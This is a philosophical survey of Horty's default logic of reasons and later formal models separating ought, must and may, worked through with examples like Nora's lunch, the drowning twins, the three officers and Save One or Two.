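A scenario is any set of the default rules, so two rules give four scenarios, including the empty one. The task is to find the scenario that an ideal reasoner would adopt. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, a set of lecture slides, does this by defining four properties that a rule can have relative to a scenario:

- A rule is **triggered** if its premise follows from the background facts together with the conclusions of the rules in the scenario.
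- A rule is **conflicted** if the negation of its conclusion follows from those facts and conclusions.
- A rule is **defeated** if there is a stronger triggered rule whose conclusion, together with the background facts, contradicts its own.
- A rule is **binding** if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

The slides leave the background facts out of the definition of defeat. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues 2024) includes them, which is better for reasons for action because actions that are logically compatible can still conflict. For example, going to lunch conflicts with helping at the roadside only because Nora doesn't have time for both.

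A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it and each rule's premise rests ultimately on the background facts. Horty adds the second condition to exclude scenarios in which a rule such as A → A supplies its own premise and nothing else supports A. An extension is everything that follows from the background facts and the conclusions of the rules in a proper scenario.

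In Nora's case, the background facts are that she promised to go to lunch, that the victims need help, and that she can't both go to lunch and help them. One rule leads from her promise to going to lunch, and a stronger one leads from the victims' need to helping them.

| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | both rules | neither | lunch rule | help rule |
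| Lunch rule | both rules | help rule | lunch rule | neither |
| Help rule | both rules | lunch rule | lunch rule | help rule |
| Both rules | both rules | both rules | lunch rule | neither |

The first and last columns match only in the third row, so the scenario with just the help rule is the only proper one. Its extension contains the conclusions that Nora helps and that she doesn't go to lunch.

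Horty defines a reason as the premise of a triggered rule. Nora's promise is still a reason to go to lunch, because the lunch rule is triggered even though it is defeated. Ross wanted to say the same about a promise that someone rightly breaks.

One rule's conclusion can also be another's premise. If Eric says that Tweety is a bird, his statement is a reason to conclude that Tweety is a bird, and Tweety's being a bird is a reason to conclude that Tweety flies.

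Some sets of rules have no proper scenario. Suppose a soldier has a standing order to switch on a lamp, and a stronger order to switch it off whenever it is on. If a scenario contains the first order, that order triggers the second, which defeats it. If a scenario doesn't contain the first order, nothing stops that order from being binding. Horty mentions three responses: banning such circular rules, generalising the definition of a proper scenario, or accepting that some sets of rules have none.

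### The conflict account and the disjunctive account

A set of rules can also have more than one proper scenario. Thomason (2012), in *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's book, explains Horty's two ways of deriving oughts in this case. On the conflict account, it ought to be that p if *some* extension contains p. On the disjunctive account, it ought to be that p only if *every* extension contains p.

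The two accounts differ about your dinner promises to the identical twins. The promises give two equally strong rules, and you can't follow both, so there are two proper scenarios, one for each promise. In one extension you dine with only the first twin, and in the other with only the second.

On the conflict account, you ought to dine with the first twin and you ought to dine with the second. You also ought *not* to dine with the first, because the second extension contains that conclusion. This contradicts principle D of standard deontic logic, which rules out conflicting oughts. But it isn't true that you ought to dine with both, since no extension contains both dinners.

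On the disjunctive account, you ought to dine with one twin or the other, but there is no particular twin you ought to dine with. D holds as long as there is at least one extension and the background facts are consistent, because no extension then contains both p and ¬p. K holds too, because each extension contains whatever follows from its contents. If there is no proper scenario, there are no extensions, so every proposition is trivially in all of them and everything ought to be the case. The weight-based definition of ought has the same problem when no option is best.

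Now suppose your father is rushed to hospital, which gives you a stronger reason to go to him than either promise gives you to keep it. You can't both go to him and dine with a twin. The new rule defeats both of the others, so there is only one proper scenario, and on both accounts you ought to go to the hospital.

Although the conflict account allows conflicting oughts, it doesn't lead to deontic explosion. In the extension where you dine with the second twin, you don't dine with the first, so the conditional "if you dine with the first twin, you rob a bank" is trivially true. On the conflict account, this conditional ought to be the case, and you also ought to dine with the first twin. K would then imply that you ought to rob a bank. But the two oughts come from different extensions, and neither extension contains the robbery. It therefore isn't true that you ought to rob a bank, and K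 fails.

Thomason thinks that Horty successfully rebuts the arguments against conflicts between all-things-considered oughts, and that both accounts are viable. The ought-most-reason principle requires the disjunctive account, because you don't have most reason to dine with either twin. You would owe an apology to whichever twin you let down, but that doesn't support the conflict account. Nora also owes her friend an apology when she stops at the accident, though it isn't true that she ought to go to lunch. Owing an apology shows that you had a reason, and on both accounts you have a reason to dine with each twin.

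The conflict account is much less plausible for beliefs. Reiter's standard example concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, so one extension implies that Nixon was a pacifist and the other that he wasn't. Horty calls it crazy to believe everything that appears in at least one extension, since you would then believe both conclusions.

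The disjunctive approach can go wrong about beliefs too. In another of Horty's examples, your parents have half a million dollars each, and you want to put down a large deposit on a yacht, which you will lose unless you inherit at least half a million. Your brother says your father is leaving his money to him and your mother is leaving hers to you. Your sister says your mother is leaving her money to her and your father is leaving his to you. Both are normally reliable. You inherit half a million in each extension, so it seems that you should pay the deposit, but your brother may be right about your father and your sister about your mother, in which case you will get nothing. The conclusion that you ought to dine with one of the twins seems safer, because you know you made both promises.

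### Oughts without reasons of their own

Default logic also avoids the question of how one reason follows from another. Nair and Horty imagine someone with $15 who has promised to lend $5 to a friend tomorrow and to give $5 to charity. A film tonight costs $7, so he ought not to see it. If every ought needs a corresponding reason, he must have a reason not to see the film, and a logician has to explain how that reason follows from the promises. The attempt to explain this with closure and conjunction principles led to explosion.

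On Horty's account, the only reasons are the two promises. The extension contains the conclusions that he keeps both, and these and the facts about his money entail that he doesn't see the film. He therefore ought not to see it, although no rule has that conclusion. This explanation is natural, but it leaves some odd oughts. If you ought to post a letter, the extension also contains "you post it or burn it", so Ross's paradox remains for oughts. The paradox disappears for reasons, because no rule leads from your wanting the job to that disjunction.

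### One strong reason against several weak ones

Suppose there is one reason of weight 5 for an act A and three reasons, each of weight 2, for an incompatible act B. If weights add, the reasons for B outweigh the reason for A by 6 to 5. In default logic, the rule for A is stronger than each of the three rules for B, so it defeats each of them. The only proper scenario contains just the rule for A, and both accounts imply that one ought to do A.

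The difference arises because a priority order contains less information than a set of weights. If the reason for A had a weight of 100, the order of the four rules would be the same, but B should lose. A method that uses only the order therefore cannot favour B in the first case and A in the second.

The same limitation affects ties. If the first twin also offers you a lift home, that should break the tie in the first twin's favor. But the offer is a weaker reason than your promise to the second twin, so the rule based on that promise defeats it. The two promises are still equally strong, and both proper scenarios remain.

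When there is exactly one reason for each option and only one option can be taken, default logic and weighing give the same results. The rule for an option forms a proper scenario by itself exactly when no other rule is stronger, so the proper scenarios correspond to the options of greatest weight. On the disjunctive account, an ought is whatever these options have in common, as it is when ought is defined in terms of weights.

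The obvious repair is to treat the three reasons for B together as a fourth reason. This means adding a rule, stronger than the rule for A, whose premise is the conjunction of the three reasons' premises. Nair and Horty consider this repair for a case similar to the bridge toll. A man wouldn't make an inconvenient trip to see either of two aunts alone, but he would make it to see both.

Nair and Horty find the repair unsatisfactory because it adds a combined reason without explaining how that reason is related to the original ones. If it is independent of them, as Pollock assumed about combined reasons, it would be a coincidence that seeing both aunts is a better reason than seeing one. If it derives from them, the logic needs a rule for deriving its strength, and they knew of no successful attempt to find one. The repair is also cumbersome, since ten reasons for an act can be combined in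 1,013 ways, and each combination may need its own place in the order.

Independence has the advantage of allowing for reasons that combine unexpectedly, as heat and rain do. In one of Nair and Horty's examples, each of two symptoms is a reason to give a certain drug, but together they suggest a disease for which the drug is unsuitable. Default logic can represent this with a strong rule against giving the drug when both symptoms are present. It can therefore represent any verdict about combined reasons, but only after someone has judged how strong the combination is. Nair's approach of adding only non-derivative reasons is meant to explain that judgement, though it too is incomplete.

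### Reasons for ranking one reason above another

So far the priority order has been fixed, but people also give reasons for thinking that one reason is stronger than another. Horty allows for this by letting rules have conclusions about priorities.

Suppose that an old national law requires a shop to open on a certain day, and a recent state law requires it to close.

1. The national law is a reason to open.
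2. The state law is a reason to close.
3. National laws normally take precedence over state laws, which is a reason to rank rule 1 above rule 2.
4. Recent laws normally take precedence over old ones, which is a reason to rank rule 2 above rule 1.
5. The constitution is a reason to rank rule 3 above rule 4.

The proper scenario contains rules 1, 3 and 5, so the shop ought to open. The priorities determine which rules are binding, and the binding rules determine the priorities. Horty avoids circularity by testing whole scenarios. For each one, he derives the priorities from it and the background facts, then checks whether its rules are exactly those that are binding under these priorities. The scenario with rules 2, 4 and 5 fails, because rule 5 makes rule 3 stronger than rule 4.

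### Excluding a reason

Horty handles undercutting in a similar way. He adds a predicate, Out, so that a rule's conclusion can be that another rule is out of consideration. His only other change is to the definition of "triggered", which now also requires that the scenario not exclude the rule.

In his example, an object looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. If a reliable friend says that it isn't red, her word defeats this reason in the ordinary way. If instead you have taken a drug that makes everything look red, that is a reason to exclude the rule that treats looking red as a reason. You then have no reason to believe that the object is red, and no reason to believe that it isn't. If you have also taken an antidote, the rule about the drug is itself excluded, and the object's looking red is a reason again. Colin's promise to consider only his son's interests works like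 the drug. It excludes his concern for public education, so his son's prospects at the private school settle the question.

These cases bear on a dispute about whether morality depends on general principles. Jonathan Dancy argues that it doesn't, because a fact can be a reason in one situation and not in another. Horty's earlier article *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) applies default logic to this argument. In the example of the drug, whether looking red is a reason varies with the situation, but a few general rules explain how it varies, so Dancy's conclusion doesn't follow.

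Several philosophers, including Dancy and Schroeder, regard exclusion as the extreme case of weakening, in which a reason's weight falls to zero. Horty once developed a formal theory on which a rule is excluded when its priority falls below a threshold. This implies that whatever excludes a rule also excludes every weaker rule, which Horty now denies. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel orders him to ignore the major. The soldier should obey the captain, even though the captain's order is weaker than the major's, which the colonel excluded.

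Sometimes the implication seems right. If we disregard a mathematician's proof because she is too unreliable, we should also disregard the proof of someone even less reliable. Horty can add the implication as an extra premise in such cases. This flexibility is a good argument for separating exclusion from weakness, since a theory that treated them as the same couldn't allow for the officers example.

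Horty's view that a weaker reason can exclude a stronger one seems wrong in an army, where a captain can't cancel a colonel's order by telling soldiers to ignore it. Horty tentatively suggests protecting the colonel's order by building into it the conclusion that it isn't excluded. On the definitions above, however, this leaves a second proper scenario, in which the captain's order excludes both the colonel's order and its protection. Making the protection a separate rule with the colonel's authority works better. The captain's order doesn't exclude that rule, so the rule defeats the captain's order.

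### The three officers' orders

A different puzzle about officers tests the definition of defeat. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) presents it as a well-known example. Corporal O'Reilly has three standing orders. The Captain has ordered that the heating be on during the winter, the Major that the window stay shut during the winter, and the Colonel that the window be open whenever the heating is on. It is winter, and the Colonel outranks the Major, who outranks the Captain.

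One simple method is to apply the strongest triggered rule, then repeat. At the start, only the Captain's and the Major's orders are triggered. O'Reilly follows the Major's and keeps the window shut, then follows the Captain's and turns on the heating. This triggers the Colonel's order, but the window is already settled, so O'Reilly ends up disobeying the highest-ranking officer.

Horty's definitions give a different answer. The scenario containing the Captain's and the Major's orders isn't proper, because in it the Colonel's order is triggered and defeats the Major's. The only proper scenario contains the Captain's and the Colonel's orders, so the heating ought to be on and the window open. This result depends on assessing defeat relative to the whole scenario, rather than in the order in which the rules become triggered.

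But O'Reilly could also leave the heating off and the window shut. If we give disobeying the Captain, the Major and the Colonel weights of 1, 2 and 3, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Orders disobeyed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on, window open | Major's | 2 |
| Heating on, window shut | Colonel's | 3 |
| Heating off, window shut | Captain's | 1 |
| Heating off, window open | Captain's and Major's | 3 |

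By this measure, he ought to leave the heating off and the window shut, because he then disobeys only the lowest-ranking officer. Horty's logic rules this out because the other two orders conflict with the Captain's only when taken together.

*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* mentions the argument that the Colonel's order implies that the heating should be off if the window is shut. If we add this as a rule with the Colonel's rank, there are two proper scenarios, one with the heating on and the window open, and the other with the heating off and the window shut. On the disjunctive account, O'Reilly ought to have the heating on if and only if the window is open, but the logic doesn't determine which scenario to bring about. The answer therefore depends partly on what the Colonel meant. If the question is which orders it would be least bad to disobey, the weighing answer seems better.

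The simple definition of defeat has a related weakness. Suppose Nora has promised to go to lunch, but her reasons to visit a dying relative and to take an injured child to hospital are each stronger than that promise. If she can do any two of these things but not all three, she should clearly miss the lunch. But neither of the stronger rules contradicts the lunch rule by itself, so nothing defeats it, and the scenario that keeps the lunch and leaves out the dying relative is proper. The natural remedy is to let several rules defeat another jointly. Horty (2007) discusses a fuller definition of defeat in *Defaults with Priorities*.

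### Proofs and learned rules

Finding an extension can require checking many scenarios, since n rules give 2ⁿ of them. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini 2025) presents a proof system that works step by step. Each line of a proof carries one set of formulas that must follow from the premises, and another set that must not, for the rules used so far to apply. One can therefore check each step without working out a whole extension. For example, the rule that a man at prayer ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes holding scripture) could have the condition that it isn't known to be night.

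Piazza and Sabatini prove that their system is complete for credulous consequence, which means that it can derive whatever at least one extension contains. Their extensions follow a variant of Reiter's definition and don't use Horty's priorities, but the idea matches the conflict account. They argue that requiring agreement among all extensions would exclude viable obligations too early. That is a good reason to use credulous consequence for surveying the obligations that might apply. It is a less persuasive reason to use it for determining what a person finally ought to do, because that person would still have to choose between the twins.

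These methods also take the rules as given. Thomason points out that nobody has a good theory of how people learn default rules. A flightless bird may be evidence against the rule that birds fly, or just an exception to it, and it is hard to say what makes the difference.

Some computer scientists avoid the general problem by having an artificial agent learn its rules from corrections. Baum and colleagues designed an agent that delivers parcels across a bridge and may come across people drowning or standing in its way. When it acts wrongly, a "moral judge" names the act it should have done and the reason for it, and the agent revises its rules or priorities. If there are several proper scenarios, the agent picks one at random. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), Dargasz built a first version that learned such rules in a simulation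 and acted on them. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a later system that also uses Horty's logic.

### Whether the logic supports the reasons-first view

Horty's theory derives oughts from facts, rules and priorities, without any oughts among the premises. Nair and Horty say that a logic of reasons needn't settle what reasons are, just as standard logic shows how propositions are related without settling what propositions are. So the derivation may not support the reasons-first view, although it looks like evidence for it.

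The rival views can use the same logic. Broome could say that a reason is whatever serves as a triggered rule's premise in the correct explanation of what someone ought to do. Reasons would then depend on ought, even though the logic derives oughts from reasons. McHugh and Way could treat default rules as good patterns of reasoning, which preserve fittingness other things equal. Someone who puts value first could rank the rules by how much value is at stake.

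The logic can't settle the dispute because it doesn't explain which rules there are. The definitions allow a rule that leads from Nora's promise to her robbing a bank. Excluding it requires knowing that a promise to have lunch is a reason to have lunch and not a reason to rob a bank. A reasons-first philosopher takes such truths as basic, and the others explain them in terms of ought, fittingness or value. The same definitions apply to the Tweety example, where the rules concern what is normally the case.

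Default logic helps the reasons-first view by showing that a theory can explain undercutting by reasons alone, as long as some reasons are reasons to disregard others. It also partly answers Fogal and Risberg's complaint about strength, since one reason can be stronger than another because of further reasons. But rule 5 in the shop example is simply assumed, and if someone offered a competing reason to rank rule 4 first, the logic would need another priority to decide between them. Eventually a philosopher has to accept a ranking without a further reason or leave the conflict unresolved.

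The reasons-first view doesn't determine which account of ought is correct either. If the conflict account is right, you ought to dine with each twin even though you don't have most reason to dine with either. Reasons would still explain both oughts, so a philosopher can accept the reasons-first view and reject the ought-most-reason principle.

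## Formal models that separate what one ought to do from what one must do

Horty's logic has only one verdict, "ought", so it can't distinguish the lunch, which Nora must go to, from the theatre, which she merely ought to choose over a book. In *Formalizing Reasons, Oughts, and Requirements*, Mullins first tries to get both verdicts from a single kind of reason.

Mullins simplifies Horty's model so that each reason only supports a proposition, but a stronger reason still defeats a weaker one that conflicts with it. He then forms the largest consistent sets of the propositions supported by undefeated reasons. You must do something if it follows from every such set, and you ought to do it if it follows from at least one. You may do something unless you must not do it. Horty's disjunctive and conflict accounts were rival accounts of ought. Mullins uses the first for must and the second for ought.

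Suppose twins are drowning at opposite ends of a lake and you can reach only one. There are two largest consistent sets, one for each twin. So you must save one of them, you ought to save the first, you ought to save the second, and you may choose either. In this model "must" implies "ought" and "ought" implies "may", as the linguistic evidence suggests.

The problem is that the model separates what you ought to do from what you must do only when undefeated reasons conflict. Otherwise there is only one largest set, and you must do whatever you ought to do. If you can save several strangers by throwing yourself on a grenade, and your reason to save them is stronger than your reason to run, the model implies that you must throw yourself on it.

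Mullins takes another problem case from Raz. Mary has equally good reasons to visit her mother and to go to the theatre. The model implies that she must do one or the other and may not stay at home. In the model, her choice also has exactly the same structure as the case of the drowning twins, though choosing between two pleasant outings is very different from choosing whom to let drown.

### Why a difference in strength isn't enough

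One repair is to let only reasons above a certain strength require anything, while weaker ones can support only oughts. Mullins finds a version of this in Scanlon's later work. The repair deals with Mary's case because both of her reasons may fall below the threshold. If so, she ought to visit her mother and ought to go to the theatre, but is permitted to skip both.

The threshold view gives the wrong result in the grenade case. If the threshold is low enough for a lunch promise to require something, then your much stronger reason to save several lives is above it too, and you would have to throw yourself on the grenade. Similarly, in self-defence, your reason to fight off an attacker may be far stronger than your reason not to hit him, but you do nothing wrong by not fighting back. Mullins admits that he has tested only a crude version of the threshold view, but these cases suggest that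 how strong a reason is and whether it requires anything are separate matters.

### Mullins's model with purely justifying reasons

Mullins therefore adopts Gert and Greenspan's distinction between requiring and justifying. Every reason in his second model can justify, but only some can also require. Unlike Gert, he gives each reason a single strength, whether it is justifying or requiring. The definitions change as follows.

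- You **must** do something if it follows from every largest consistent set of what your undefeated requiring reasons support. A stronger reason can defeat a requiring reason even if the stronger one only justifies.
- You **ought** to do something if it follows from at least one largest set of what your undefeated justifying reasons support, counting only sets that fit with some way of meeting your requirements.
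- You **may** do something, as before, unless you must not do it.

Suppose that Nora has flu on the day of the lunch. Her promise is a requiring reason to go, and the flu is a stronger, purely justifying reason to stay in bed. The flu defeats the promise, so she doesn't have to go. On these definitions she ought to stay in bed, but she doesn't have to, because a purely justifying reason can't make an act required.

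Mary's reasons are purely justifying, so she may ignore both, while the drowning twins give you requiring reasons, so you must save one of them. The model thus distinguishes a choice between pleasures from a tragic choice. In the grenade case, Mullins also treats the reason to save the strangers as purely justifying. That reason is stronger than your reason to run, so you ought to throw yourself on the grenade, but you don't have to.

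This last step is hard to accept, because you would surely have to save the strangers if you could do so without any sacrifice. Anna's reason to give isn't merely enticing for the same reason. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz, in *Supererogation and the Limits of Reasons*, treat such rescues as a decisive objection to a similar view. Yet if the reason to save the strangers can require you to act, the model can't make the sacrifice supererogatory. If your reason to run isn't stronger, you must throw yourself on the grenade. If it is stronger, it defeats the reason to save the strangers, and you no longer ought to throw yourself on the grenade.

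Mullins mentions that further reasoning could settle which role a reason has in a situation. For example, a reason to save lives might require action only when the sacrifice is small. But then this further reasoning would explain why a larger sacrifice is optional, and the model would only represent the result.

### Knoks and Streit's model

Knoks and Streit, in *Beyond reasons and obligations*, use the same two kinds of reason but let the purely justifying ones work differently. A case in their model has four parts:

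- the **settled facts**, which are Horty's background facts;
- a set of **justifying reasons**;
- a set of **requiring reasons**, all of which also belong to the justifying reasons;
- a **priority order** like Horty's.

As in Mullins's model, reasons have no premises, so none has to wait for another to trigger it.

A method adapted from the computer scientist Gerhard Brewka settles conflicts between reasons. It first completes the priority order, so that every reason has a definite rank. It then starts with the highest-ranked reason and works down, adding each reason that is consistent with those already chosen and with the settled facts. The result is a **Brewka scenario**. If the original order left some pairs unranked, it can be completed in several ways, which may lead to different Brewka scenarios.

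Suppose Nora could take a class from nine to eleven, attend a rehearsal from ten to twelve, or meet a friend at half past eleven. Her reason for the class is the strongest and her reason to meet the friend is the weakest. Knoks and Streit's method selects the class, rejects the rehearsal because it clashes with the class, and then adds the meeting with the friend. On Mullins's definition, the rehearsal defeats the meeting, even though the class defeats the rehearsal. Knoks and Streit's result is better, since Nora has time for both the class and the meeting.

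Their other new notion is a **stable scenario**, which is any set that contains all the requiring reasons and some, all or none of the purely justifying ones. In effect, you may invoke a purely justifying reason or leave it aside, but you can't leave aside a requiring reason. Each stable scenario has its own Brewka scenarios, and these determine three verdicts:

- **Ought:** something ought to be so if it follows from the settled facts and every Brewka scenario built from the requiring reasons alone.
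- **Must:** something must be so if it follows from every Brewka scenario of every stable scenario.
- **Can:** something is permissible if it follows from at least one Brewka scenario of at least one stable scenario.

### Save One or Two

Knoks and Streit test these definitions on a case from Muñoz and Pummer's *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*. Alice and Bob are trapped in a collapsing building. You can save either of them without any sacrifice, or save both and lose your legs.

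The only relevant settled fact is that you lose your legs if you save both. There are two requiring reasons, to save Alice and to save Bob, and one purely justifying reason, to keep your legs. None is ranked above another, so there are two stable scenarios, one with the reason to keep your legs and one without it. When all three reasons are present, there are six ways to rank them, but only the top two reasons matter, because you can act on any two but not all three.

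| Stable scenario | Two highest reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob | Alice, Bob | Save both, lose your legs |
| Alice, Bob, legs | Alice, Bob | Save both, lose your legs |
| Alice, Bob, legs | Alice, legs | Save only Alice, keep your legs |
| Alice, Bob, legs | Bob, legs | Save only Bob, keep your legs |

The first row uses only the requiring reasons, so you ought to save both. You save at least one person in every row, so you must save at least one. In the last two rows you save only one and keep your legs, so you may do that and don't have to save both. You don't walk away in any row, so walking away is not permitted. These are the verdicts most people would give.

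The definitions also imply that you ought to lose your legs, because saving both entails it. As in standard deontic logic, inheritance implies that you ought to do something that no reason supports.

Knoks and Streit prove that whatever must be so ought to be so, and whatever ought to be so is permissible. The requiring reasons by themselves form a stable scenario, so whatever follows from all the Brewka scenarios also follows from those that give the oughts. At least one scenario that gives the oughts always exists, so what ought to be so is also permissible. They also prove that no contradiction is ever required or permissible, and that two things each ought to be so exactly when both together ought to be. Oughts therefore never conflict. Permissions don't combine this way, since you may save both people and you may keep your legs, but you can't do both.

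### The All or Nothing Problem

In a variant of the case, you lose your legs whether you save one person or two. Joe Horton published this puzzle in 2017, using two children and the loss of your arms. It seems permissible to save neither, because the sacrifice is so great. It seems wrong to save only one, because you could save the other at no further cost. Horton adds the seemingly obvious principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the first rather than the second. So you ought to save neither rather than save only one. But surely morality shouldn't discourage someone who is willing to save one person from doing so.

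Horton's own solution is that if you are willing to make the sacrifice for one child, you ought to save both and are no longer permitted to save neither. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, points out two problems. Anyone who makes a sacrifice to help others was willing to make it, so on this solution nobody's sacrifice is supererogatory. And if two people both save neither child, the one who was willing to make the sacrifice does wrong, while the one who was never willing does not.

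Pummer instead rejects the principle. Suppose that one button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and also a further child's foot. Pressing either will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may press neither, but it would be wrong to press the first when you could press the second. The principle then implies that if you aren't going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die, which is absurd. Pummer says that if you aren't going to do the best thing, you may do the next best, although it is wrong while the best is still under consideration.

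Knoks and Streit's model gives the same result. There are now only two Brewka scenarios. If the reason to keep your legs comes first, you save nobody. If the reason to save either person comes first, you lose your legs saving them, so you save the other person too. You may therefore save both or neither, you must not save exactly one, and you ought to save both.

We find out what holds if you aren't going to save both by adding that condition to the settled facts and applying the definitions again. The requiring reasons alone then give two Brewka scenarios, one for each person. Adding the reason to keep your legs gives a third, in which you save nobody. So if you aren't going to save both, you ought to save one, but you may still save neither. Horton's principle fails, because it would imply that you must save neither.

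They also prove two weaker principles that might explain why Horton's looked obvious. If one act is permissible and another is forbidden, the first is still permissible when they are the only two options. The same is true of an act one ought to do. But, as one of their reviewers complained, this explains less than it seems to, because both principles hold whether or not the second act is forbidden.

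The case is a serious problem for Paul McNamara's simpler way of separating ought from must. His logic keeps the ranking of worlds and the link between ought and the best ones, but adds a threshold for worlds that are good enough. One must do whatever one does in every world above the threshold. This is the natural way to add requirements to the definition of ought in terms of greatest weight, and it works for Save One or Two. But saving one person at the cost of your legs seems better than saving nobody. So if saving nobody is good enough, saving one is too, and on this logic it can't be wrong.

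Using two separate strengths avoids this. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz illustrate the approach with simple numbers. The last column applies Muñoz and Pummer's rule that you should set aside the option you have ruled out and compare only the rest.

| Option | Requiring strength | Justifying strength | Permissible? | If you won't save both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save nobody | 0 | 15 | Yes, since 15 > 10 | Yes, since 15 > 5 |
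| Save one | 5 | 5 | No, since 5 < 10 | Yes, since 5 > 0 |
| Save both | 10 | 10 | Yes, since 10 > 5 | Ruled out |

### Where the two models disagree

If we represent Save One or Two in Mullins's model in the same way, the model implies that you must save both and lose your legs. Your reason to keep your legs conflicts only with saving both, not with saving Alice or saving Bob, so however strong it is, it defeats neither requiring reason. The same weakness let Nora's lunch survive two stronger reasons in default logic. If we instead count the reasons to save Alice and Bob as purely justifying, the model implies that you don't have to save anyone, and that you ought to save both and also ought to keep your legs. Adding a requiring reason to save Alice or Bob would restore the requirement to save someone, but Knoks and Streit think this just writes the desired answer into the description.

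The conflict account produces the conflicting oughts. Shyam Nair suggested replacing it with the disjunctive account, but on that account it is no longer true that you ought to save both.

The models also differ on permission. For Mullins, you may do anything that you aren't required not to do. For Knoks and Streit, an act is permissible only if some combination of your reasons leads to it. Suppose you could hum while you rescue Alice, and no reason bears on humming. Humming is then permissible on Mullins's definition, but neither permissible nor forbidden on Knoks and Streit's. It would be easy to add a second, weaker notion of permission, and the ordinary use of "may" seems to require one.

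Neither model adds up reasons. Under Knoks and Streit's model, you may save nobody even if losing your legs would save a million people, as long as no single person's need outranks your reason to keep your legs.

The sharpest disagreement is about ought. Mullins's model implies that Nora, who has flu, ought to stay in bed. Knoks and Streit's model implies that she ought to go to lunch, because her promise is her only requiring reason and oughts depend only on requiring reasons. In their model she may stay in bed, but the flu doesn't affect what she ought to do, and neither would pneumonia.

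### Whether requiring reasons are what "most reason" meant

Most people would say that Nora has most reason to stay in bed. If so, Knoks and Streit's model violates the ought-most-reason principle. Mullins says that his model also departs from it, since what a person ought to do in his model depends on the best justifying reasons. When these tie, she ought to do each of two things, though she doesn't have most reason to do either. But he at least counts every reason in favour of an act when working out whether she ought to do it.

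Muñoz and Pummer hold that how strongly an act is favoured depends only on how much requiring reason there is for it, so purely justifying reasons don't count. There is a good argument for this. Your reason to keep a kidney is strong enough to make it permissible to refuse a stranger who needs it. If that reason favoured keeping the kidney just as strongly, giving it away wouldn't be the better act, and so wouldn't be supererogatory.

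Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz go further and think that whatever merely justifies doesn't count in favour of anything, and so isn't a reason. The fact that your kidney is yours doesn't count against donating it, but it does mean that you don't have to. They call such a thing a prerogative, and think it may come from rights that people hold against themselves and can waive. On this reading, Knoks and Streit's model fits the ought-most-reason principle quite well, since the requiring reasons are the only reasons, and the priorities among them determine what a person ought to do. The stronger principle, that people *must* do what they have most reason to do, fails. The reasons-first view fails too, because requirements then depend on prerogatives, which aren't reasons.

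On this reading, the flu can't be a purely justifying reason, because being ill plainly counts in favour of staying in bed. Losing your legs likewise counts against saving both people. We can fix this by counting such facts twice, once as a requiring reason and once as a prerogative. You would then have a requiring reason to keep your legs, weaker than the reason to save Alice or the reason to save Bob, and an unranked prerogative to keep them. The verdicts in Save One or Two stay the same. The original model implies that you ought to cure Bob's headache even if you could only do so by losing your legs, and this no longer follows.

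In the case of Nora's evening at the theatre, Knoks and Streit's model doesn't imply that she ought to go if her reason to go is purely justifying. If it is a requiring reason and outranks her reasons for staying in with a book, she must go. She ought to go without having to only if she also has a prerogative to spend the evening as she likes. The prerogative is believable, but the requiring reason commits us to saying that the pleasure of a play tends to require people to see it, which Gert and Metz would both deny. Mullins's model gives the right verdict with purely justifying reasons of different strengths. His treatment of ought therefore suits this case, although Knoks and Streit's suits the case of the sacrifice.

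The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another option, which is to give reasons a third strength that measures only how much they commend an act. That could cover both cases. Muñoz and Pummer object that a wrong act with enough commendation would be the best option and still be wrong. Tucker's version avoids this by using the third strength to compare only options with the same status, such as two permissible acts. The ought-most-reason principle would then apply only after requiring and justifying strengths had settled what is permissible.
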